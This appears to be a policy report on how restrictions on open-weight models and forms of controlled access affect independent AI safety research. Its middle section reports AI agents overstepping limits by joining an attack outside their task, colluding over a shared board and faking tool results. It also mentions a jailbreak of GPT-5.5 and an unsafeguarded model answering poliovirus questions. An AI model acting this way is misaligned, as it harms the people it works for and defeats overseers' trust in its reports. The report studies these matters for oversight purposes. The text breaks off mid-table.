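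The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026, would encourage the use of American open models and require regular public warnings about foreign adversaries' models. This description comes from *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a hostile editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The warnings would not restrict which models researchers can download.

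### Rules for government purchasing

The main restrictions on Chinese models already in force in the United States are purchasing rules. Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 prohibits the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that contractors may not use it either, but that the defence secretary can grant waivers case by case for purposes that include scientific research.

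The ban covers more than DeepSeek's own products. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* notes that it includes AI from companies on several government lists, AI that High Flyer supported or indirectly owns 20% of, and "successor AI" from DeepSeek and High Flyer affiliates. One of those lists is the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which Lau and colleagues report now includes Alibaba. The ban would therefore cover Alibaba's Qwen models even if the law didn't already cover AI from China in general.

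A university laboratory that uses Qwen in work under a Pentagon contract would probably need a waiver. It could still use Qwen in a project with other funding, as long as it kept the two projects separate. An independent group with no defence contracts would not be affected. A waiver protects researchers less than an automatic exemption would, because they need an official's approval and may have to wait for it.

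The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a section for fiscal 2027 titled "Improvements regarding guidance and prohibition on use of certain artificial intelligence", which is section 1651 of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Apart from its first two words, the title almost exactly matches the one that AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* gives for the existing ban, so the committee evidently wants to revise that ban. The most important detail for researchers is how the final text treats models derived from Chinese ones, since many laboratories work with fine-tuned copies. Section 1654 of the bill would also set biosecurity requirements for certain AI models that the Pentagon buys.

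The House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, eight days after a vote to begin debate in the Senate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Leaders of the two chambers then negotiated a joint version. In early December they agreed to add tighter controls on chip sales to China and expected to publish the full text within days, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than 50 years, so anything left in the final text is likely to become law.

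Other proposals would extend similar rules to civilian agencies. SecurityWeek reported that the No Adversarial AI Act would create a federal list of AI from foreign adversaries and generally stop agencies from buying or using the listed AI, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. Under the bill text on Congress.wiki, an owner could get a system removed from the list by certifying, with evidence, that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it. That might be hard for a company whose system is a fine-tuned copy of a Chinese model.

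In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and the most sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security had already ordered DeepSeek out of civilian agencies' systems. If Congress applied the proposal to research contracts, it would affect many more universities than the Pentagon rule does. But the chairmen found that the United States lacks open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance, so federal contractors would have few good substitutes.

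### Export controls from both sides

Export controls can restrict what American companies send abroad, including to Chinese developers, or what Chinese developers send to other countries. US officials have considered using the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence to sell to a named company. In 2025 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the administration held off to avoid angering Beijing, as Stan explains in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

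A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy American technology, including from suppliers it already uses. The listing wouldn't by itself stop an American researcher from downloading DeepSeek's weights, because the list controls sales to the company. She could still be affected later if DeepSeek trained fewer or weaker models.

US export controls on AI models have mostly concerned closed models. In 2024 a bill to make it easier for the president to limit exports of AI models to foreign adversaries cleared a House committee with strong bipartisan support, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *House Foreign Affairs Committee advances bill to facilitate export curbs*. It never became law. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule did not cover published weights,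 and the department dropped it four months later.

On 12 June 2026 the department went further and told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Researchers who were studying the models lost access. The order couldn't have cut off access to published weights in this way.

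China's draft controls could matter more to researchers, since Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. The first signs came in summer 2026, when Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Graham Webster of Stanford advised watching for companies that stop releasing their best models, or that release versions with government limits built in.

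The draft came in October. It proposes controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, as Shivam sets out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). The controls on models would apply to the core technology of those that were trained on important Chinese data or that meet technical thresholds:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- at least two trillion parameters
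- a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards

The first two thresholds are high. DeepSeek-V3.1 used about 30 times less computation and has about a third as many parameters than the limits would require. The ranking could cover much smaller models, because a developer that finds a more efficient way to train would reach the top ten without a bigger training run. It would also apply to models when they are newest and most useful for studying the latest risks. A developer could have trouble predicting whether its model will be in the top ten, because that depends on what its rivals release.

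As Shivam describes it, the data rule has no minimum size, so it could cover a modest model if officials decide that some of its training text is important. Officials could presumably reach that decision more easily for a model whose developer publishes the full training corpus than for one whose developer keeps it secret.

The ministry says that the controls would not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, and that most AI technology could still be exported freely. This would help businesses that only need answers from a model, but not researchers who need to fine-tune it or examine its internal activity. The news site Developers Digest reported that weights already made public would be exempt, so researchers could probably keep using the Qwen and DeepSeek models they have.

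New models might also be cleared. A ministry spokesperson told the South China Morning Post that officials would clear open-source technology immediately once a developer filed the paperwork. If that happens, the controls would be little more than a registration requirement for open models. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was still unclear what this would mean in practice. He also warned that the rules could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies, which would hurt researchers who rent computers to run models too large for their own machines.

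The promise of quick approval deserves some scepticism, since the government could also refuse a release. But the ministry has a reason to approve releases quickly, because open releases have spread Chinese models around the world.

### Penalties for distillation

American companies accuse several Chinese developers of using distillation to copy closed models without permission. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would direct the government to identify companies in China and Russia that do this. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the possible targets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

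Under the bill, the State Department would publish a list of offenders, who could then be placed on the Entity List or face sanctions that block their property. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, emphasises that distillation with the model owner's approval would remain legal. The official title in GovInfo's *H.R. 8283* (2026) also limits the bill's purpose to protecting closed-source, American-owned models from foreign adversaries. The bill therefore isn't aimed at an American university that distils an open model, or at Ai2 for training Olmo partly on GPT-4.1's answers, although OpenAI's terms may restrict some uses of those answers.

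Researchers could be affected if the US government sanctioned a company whose open models they study. Blocking sanctions generally forbid Americans from doing business with the company, which is much stricter than the Entity List. Downloading a free model might not count as doing business, because the 1977 emergency powers law behind such sanctions has an exception for information and informational materials. But a cautious university lawyer might tell researchers to stop using the company's models, and hosting sites might remove the models.

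The bill responds to a valid complaint that unauthorised copying lets competitors avoid much of the cost of developing a model. Its sponsors could reduce the side effects on research by stating that Americans may keep studying weights a sanctioned company has already published.

### The dispute over mandatory testing

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary programme in which companies would submit their most advanced models for government review. The Straits Times reported in *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* that White House officials told leading companies on 4 August that the programme would not cover open-weight models. This was a setback for Amodei, who wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

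The White House had practical reasons for its choice. The framework relies on companies' cooperation. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also rejected compulsory rules in general, predicting that they would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours.

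However, a voluntary programme for closed models leaves out open-weight models, which developers can't correct after release. Developers can also skip a voluntary test when they expect a bad result. And if governments test only closed models, the developers of those models bear a burden that competitors with open models do not.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for testing open models, and sets out the usual objection that testing their safeguards would be pointless because anyone can remove them. It notes that removal can take only minutes, and describes an experiment by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. He told a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus in a laboratory, and the model answered.

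Yoon's experiment shows why testing only the published version of a model would be misleading. Casper and colleagues recommend also testing open models after trying to remove their safeguards. The main difficulty is comparing the results with those of a closed model, whose users can't change the weights.

| How the tester treats safeguards | Closed model | Open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves them on for both | Close to what the public can use | Looks safer than it is |
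| Removes them from both | Looks more dangerous than the public version | Close to what attackers can use |
| Tries to get past the closed model's safeguards, and removes the open model's | Close to what attackers can use | Close to what attackers can use |

Whether models are tested with their safeguards on or off could decide which ones pass. With safeguards off, the best American closed models got much further than Kimi K3 in the simulated network attack, so a test of ability alone that blocked Kimi K3 would block them too. If the tester left the closed models' safeguards on and the safeguards held, Kimi K3 could fail while the more capable models passed.

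Supporters of open models could fairly complain that such a test puts these models at a permanent disadvantage, since better refusals would never help them pass. An open model could pass only if it lacked the dangerous ability, perhaps because its developer had filtered the training data, though filtering may not work for hacking. If the pass mark were strict, mandatory testing could limit how capable open models are allowed to be.

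Supporters of testing could reply that open models' disadvantage reflects a real difference in what criminals can get from open and closed models. This is the better argument if closed models' safeguards hold up against determined attackers, but it is much weaker if people regularly get past them. Officials should measure how well those safeguards hold up before they set a pass mark, and should attack closed models as hard as open ones when testing them.

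A government could also require tests without a pass mark. It would publish the results, or share the most sensitive ones with defenders. Hospitals and software companies would learn what to prepare for, and researchers would have better information about the models they study. But a developer could still release the weights of a model that the tests had shown to be dangerous.

US lawmakers haven't settled on either approach. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create federal oversight of the most advanced models and was referred to two House committees in July 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9925*, 2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. They also describe a plan by a group of business leaders to let the government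 halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. For an open model, that power would be effective only before the weights were published.

Congress can't easily force foreign developers such as Moonshot to submit models before release, though it could make testing a condition for selling to the US government. Officials can also download and test published weights without the developer's cooperation. These tests come too late to prevent the release, but they can help officials warn defenders and decide which models government agencies may use.

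A test before release would mostly delay a researcher's access to the weights, perhaps by about the two weeks that Z.ai spent on extra checks for GLM 5.3. If the law set a pass mark and the model failed, she would get the weights only if the government or the developer arranged access another way.

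## Whether controlled access could replace open release

Under controlled access, a developer keeps its weights private but lets chosen researchers study the model on set conditions. This can cover models far more capable than any a university can download, and let outsiders see what happened inside a company's own systems. But in 2026 it reached only a few groups, and a company or government decided who got in and what they could examine. Controlled access supports some research that open release can't, but it could not replace open weights for most of the work that now uses them.

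### Forms of controlled access

An ordinary API returns a model's answers to a researcher's prompts. Some companies also sell a fine-tuning API, which trains a private copy of the model on the customer's data. A research interface would let outsiders read and alter the model's internal activity while the weights stayed on the company's servers. With a good enough interface, people outside Anthropic could try the Jacobian lens on Claude. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced new access for outsiders in autumn 2026, neither promised such an interface to researchers in general.

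Researchers who need deeper access usually have to go to the developer. They may work on the weights at its offices for a single study, or join its staff for months as embedded evaluators and follow a model through training. A government institute can also test a model under an agreement with the developer.

| Form of access | Experiments it allows | What the researcher doesn't control |
| --- | --- | --- |
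| Ordinary API | Prompting | How long the model stays available, and what its safeguards block |
| Fine-tuning API | Prompting and limited fine-tuning | The same, plus the choice of training methods |
| Research interface | Reading and altering internal activity | Who may use it, and for how long |
| Work on the weights at the company | Up to everything the weights allow | The scope, the length of the visit and parts of the report |
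| Embedded evaluator | Study of checkpoints, training records and unreleased models, with staff interviews | The same, plus the choice of staff to interview |
| Government institute | Whatever the company agrees to, sometimes with safeguards off | The institute's priorities and what it publishes |
| Delayed release | Everything the weights allow, on an older model | Whether and when the model comes out |
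| Open weights, for comparison | Everything the weights allow | Which models developers release |

API users can pick their own topics and publish what they like. Researchers with deeper access can study more of the model, but they have less control over what they study and publish because the company has more secrets to protect. None of these forms of access, including open weights, lets a researcher retrain a model on a changed version of its training data unless the developer also shares that data.

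### Research through an API

OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give approved researchers free API credit, but the researchers must still follow the company's usage rules. These rules can conflict with safety research, because testing whether a model will help with an attack means asking it to help with one. The company may suspend a researcher's account for doing this, and she may worry about a lawsuit.

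In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for good-faith research. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who followed their rules for reporting flaws, and would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. To keep companies from choosing their own critics, universities or non-profits could decide who qualifies, or researchers could appeal against a suspension. This would make API research more independent, but it wouldn't allow new kinds of experiment or require a company to keep a model running.

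Companies give selected testers more access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints as well as versions close to launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. This is useful, but an independent researcher might want to study something the company has made no claims about.

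### The shutdown of 12 June 2026

Hosted access can also end without notice. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the US directive against foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, which it announced the same day. Its other models stayed available.

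Hugging Face tried Fable while investigating the July attack on its systems, so access to that model was interrupted for about five weeks at most. Researchers can resume a study after a gap like that if the same version comes back. But in June they could not know whether it would, and a student with a deadline might have had to start again on another model.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they might be exporting a restricted model if foreign employees or contractors used it, even through an internal tool that sends prompts automatically. A university laboratory under a similar order would have the same problem with its foreign students and might have to exclude them from a project or stop using the model.

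### What OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research

The July attack also led to the best-documented case of deep access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI studying what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in detail.

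| Material | What OpenAI provided |
| --- | --- |
| Records of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, but no times for individual actions |
| The message board the agents used | 1.2 million entries |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Computing | Free API credit, of which the team used about $400,000 |
| The model behind about 95% of the agents | No access, which OpenAI said was also true of its own researchers |
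| OpenAI's data systems | No direct access, but extra datasets on request |
| How the main model was trained and used | Some details redacted |

The team found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents realised the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked as experiments. Nobody could have discovered this by studying an open model, because it happened on OpenAI's computers.

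OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by looking for signs of the break-in. It then invited the team back twice, and on the last visit it provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers could then check for gaps by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that their set covered well over 95% of the relevant activity. They revised their report heavily after the later visits, so if OpenAI had stopped at two days, the public would have had a much weaker account and no easy way to tell.

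OpenAI and the team also agreed on seven questions in advance. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreed questions did not cover whether there had been similar incidents, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how their training had produced the behaviour. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations. That might explain why the agents followed each other's requests, but the team could not investigate it.

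The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation should let outsiders run the models themselves, search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, remove parts of that data to see how the behaviour changes. Tice and colleagues ran this kind of experiment by training small models with and without most text about AI. Outsiders can't do the same for the models in the July attack unless OpenAI gives them the data and a lot of computing power.

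METR and Redwood took no payment, and OpenAI let them describe the terms of the work. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, but the team states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from redactions noted in the report. The transcripts were too long to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they found many other errors and can't rule out that it misled them.

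The $400,000 of credit was nearly equal to the cost of all the pretraining in Deep Ignorance. Few independent groups could have paid that much themselves, so even the amount of analysis researchers could do depended on OpenAI's willingness to fund it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access" to his company's systems. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord whose terms included working with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

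Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) promises access comparable to an employee's, including watching models in training and talking directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose business if its findings embarrassed Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

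OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce test models for deception and other bad behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability.

| Assessor | What it will study | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with pre-approved staff contacts |
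| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with access to selected models and tests |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is much deeper than API access, but it falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says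 that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Such checks were one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside companies. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts METR's narrow assignment with its October proposal, which asked for access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but METR's proposal and OpenAI's description of the assignment support the comparison.

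Under the publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public most needs an insider for these results, since anyone can at least prompt a released model. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

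Both groups are allowed to explain how these limits affected their conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this permission an essential part of the agreement. The explanation lets readers judge how far to trust a favourable report, but it doesn't tell them what the missing evidence contained.

Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside assessors. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

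Nobody can judge the programme's findings yet. Transluce was due to start only in early December, and Apollo's work will run into 2027.

### Access through a government institute

A government institute doesn't rely on AI companies for income, and it can test models too dangerous to hand to a university. Britain's AISI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability with the model's safeguards switched off. But access still depends on the companies' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

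The limits of such an agreement became clear in spring 2026, when AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. AISI could not properly test the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

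An academic can benefit from an institute's access only by working with the institute, and then the government sets the priorities. The government's interests may also conflict with hers. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which issued the June directive.

### Publishing older models later

Delayed release would free researchers from most of these conditions. A company would sell access to its newest model but publish the weights later, when releasing them would add less to the risk of misuse.

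In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed attaching a condition to the antitrust protection that AI companies want from Congress. The companies want this protection so that they can cooperate on security, including against Chinese distillation of their models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would require those that accepted it to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk tests. The institute's main aim is to compete with China, whose models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones.

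Safety researchers could gain a lot from such a schedule. If OpenAI published GPT-4o when it shuts the model down in January 2027, other groups could repeat the original experiment on emergent misalignment and save the checkpoints that Schreiber and Goldstein lacked. The added risk would probably be small, because newer open models can already do more. That argument is weaker if governments also restrict the newer open models, since criminals would then have fewer alternatives to GPT-4o.

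Researchers would still be behind, because they would have the weights of last year's model while companies were deploying agents that behave in new ways, as OpenAI's did in July. A model that failed the risk tests would stay closed, even though researchers might want to study that failure. A company might also publish a version that differs from the one its customers used. The Manhattan Institute itself thinks there may be only a narrow range of models that can beat Chinese ones, are safe to publish and don't expose companies' trade secrets.

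### How many researchers it can serve

Supporters of controlled access can fairly argue that one close study of a frontier model may matter more than many studies of small ones. This argument is most convincing for questions about a particular company or incident. For example, the public could not have learned what OpenAI's agents did in July from research on Qwen.

The case for controlled access is less convincing for research on methods, which improves when many people try an idea and report where it fails. The outside tests of the Jacobian lens depended on open weights, and so did the 258 papers in CSET's count. By contrast, OpenAI admitted three people for six days in the summer and four organisations in the autumn. OpenAI could admit more, but it would have to vet each team, provide a secure place to work and review the team's report.

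A research interface could serve many more people than office visits, and it would allow some of the experiments that now require weights. If a university or public body decided who could use it, and the company promised to keep each model available for several years, the interface would be the closest substitute for open weights. But the company could still see every experiment, and a government could shut the service down.

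### What public computing programmes add

Open weights also help fewer researchers than they could, because large models are expensive to run and even more expensive to train further. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. That would require about 41 H100 chips, or roughly $1 million of hardware at the early-2025 price of $25,000 per chip. Methods that train only a small set of added weights cost much less, but they can't replace full fine-tuning in every study.

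Public computing programmes lend researchers the hardware needed to fine-tune large open-weight models. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which offers time on computers supplied by public agencies and companies. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would use less than 1% of them.

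More computing time would also make small-model research more reliable. Tice and colleagues could afford only one run for each type of training text. Running each of their four main conditions two more times would take about 160,000 chip-hours, or $320,000 at $2 an hour. A national programme could cover that with a modest award, but it would be a large expense for a non-profit.

Under these programmes, the state still chooses the projects and may restrict the models. A government that keeps Chinese models off its own systems might not allow Qwen on a computer it lends to universities. A researcher who lost her allocation could still take her copy of the weights to another machine. But public computing can't give her a closed model's weights, and if developers stopped publishing strong models, she could run only old ones, however much computing she had.

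## Whether restrictions would set back independent safety research

The argument that restrictions on open models would harm independent safety research has four premises:

1. Independent groups can't train models on the scale of the best closed ones.
2. Some valuable safety studies need a model's weights or its training data.
3. The restriction would take away the weights or data that those studies use.
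4. Nothing else would replace them.

CSET's count of 258 papers supports the claim that many research methods require model weights, and only a few groups have had controlled access so far. It is less clear to what extent independent groups could train their own models, and how much each restriction would set back their research.

### What independent groups could train themselves

Olmo 3's final training run provides a rough price per operation. Epoch AI has published estimates of the computation behind many other models, and at Olmo's price their final runs would have cost roughly this much:

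| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at Olmo 3's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 32B | Open | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $2.75 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | $10 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $13 million |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $150 million |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5 × 10²⁶ | $1.1 billion |

Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The costs also leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can easily exceed the cost of the final run.

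Of these training runs, EleutherAI could afford only Olmo's, which would take nearly its whole annual budget. FAR.AI's $30 million in funding commitments would cover less than a fifth of the cost of GPT-5's run. So the first premise is true of closed frontier models, and no independent group is close to changing that.

It is less certain that public funding could replace the best open models. Training Kimi K2.5 took only about five times as much computation as training Olmo 3 32B, and in January 2026 Kimi was about 7 points behind the best closed model on Epoch's index of general ability. A public programme could afford a training run of that size, since Ai2's project with the National Science Foundation and Nvidia is worth $152 million over five years. But money for chips would not be enough. Ai2's Olmo was behind even some models of its own size, which suggests that Ai2 also lacked data,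 staff or experience that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had. Any rule that banned publishing models above a certain ability would also apply to publicly funded models.

### Models already released

Researchers can keep using most of the models they already have. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3.1 takes up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Webster noted in Transpacifica that copies stay online even if a developer withdraws a model. China's draft export controls would exempt technology already in the public domain, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Of the rules under discussion, only a US ban on running Chinese models would clearly affect copies that researchers already hold.

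The loss is therefore mostly in future models, and some of the models that researchers will lack in 2027 would have been closed even without restrictions. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, in the weeks after China published its draft, Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. The draft may not be the reason. Epoch lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API, and Webster attributed Alibaba's decision to close a later flagship to business strategy.

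### If all new open releases stopped

A complete stop to open releases is unlikely, but it is the worst case for independent safety research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. This estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The best closed models have gained about 14 points a year on that scale since September 2024.

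If closed models keep that pace and no new open model appears, the lag after t years is

lag in months = 4 + 12t

gap in points = 14 × lag ÷ 12

| Time since the stop | Lag | Gap | A gap of similar size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 16 months | About 19 points | o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) |
| Two years | 28 months | About 33 points | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |

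The calculation starts from a gap that is a little too small. Four months at this pace is about 5 points, but Epoch measured an average gap of 8, probably because closed models improve in jumps. Starting from 8 gives a gap of 22 points after one year and 36 after two.

How far open-weight models would lag behind closed ones at the start of a restriction is uncertain. Epoch AI previously estimated the lag at three months, and its *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But these estimates differ by only a few months, and stopping open-weight releases would add twelve months to the lag every year.

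Research on training data would be least affected by such a gap. Researchers in this area train small models, so the quality of the latest large model matters little to them. But they also depend on each other's releases, as Tice and colleagues did on Deep Ignorance and Olmo 3. If a stop on releases covered small research models too, each group would have to redo the others' work or rely on older releases.

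Researchers would also still be able to develop new methods for some time. The Jacobian lens that Anthropic used on Claude in 2026 refines a method first shown on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Of the 258 papers that Miller and colleagues counted, 49 used GPT-2 and 50 used Llama 3. GPT-2's count is high partly because the sample goes back to 2019, when the model was new, but it still suggests that researchers keep using a model for many years.

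Restrictions would most set back studies of what the newest systems do. GPT-6 Astra came only about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could break into AISI's harder simulated network and Sol could not. Researchers working with models 16 months behind the newest ones would miss several changes of that kind. They would also miss changes in behaviour such as recognising a safety test, if older models do this less often or differently.

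Outsiders would also find it harder to check what companies report. When Nanda's team failed to reproduce Anthropic's rhyme-planning result on Qwen 3.6 27B, they could not tell whether they had made a mistake or Qwen was too weak. If open models fall further behind, more failed replications will be ambiguous in this way, and companies will be able to dismiss them more easily.

If all open releases had ended at the start of August 2025, some recent safety research would have had fewer models and less data to work with. Schreiber and Goldstein would not have had DeepSeek-V3.1, which showed the strongest emergent misalignment of any open model they tested. They could still have found the effect in Qwen3-235B, but in only one open model instead of two. Nanda would have had to test the Jacobian lens on an older Qwen, and Tice and colleagues would have had neither the Deep Ignorance checkpoint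 nor Olmo 3's data.

### How much research depends on Chinese models

If the US banned Chinese models or China limited their export, researchers could still use models from elsewhere. How much they would lose depends on how many studies use Chinese models and how good the alternatives are.

The closest count of such studies is CSET's, which covers research of all kinds. Of its 258 entries, 17 (about 7%) concern Alibaba's two Qwen families, the only Chinese models in the sample. This is a poor guide to 2026, because the first Qwen model came out in September 2023 and the sample ends in 2024. Many more papers probably use Chinese models now, since these have recently had more downloads on Hugging Face than American ones.

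For safety research, the evidence consists of examples. The two open-weight models that became misaligned in every one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs are Chinese, as is the model on which Nanda tested the Jacobian lens. By contrast, Deep Ignorance and Alignment Pretraining used small models that the researchers trained themselves. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that losing Chinese models could be devastating for research institutions. That seems right for groups that study large, recent models, but exaggerated for groups that work on training data.

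The last column below shows how far the alternatives trail on Epoch's scores. It gives the time between an open model's release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Released | Score | Months behind |
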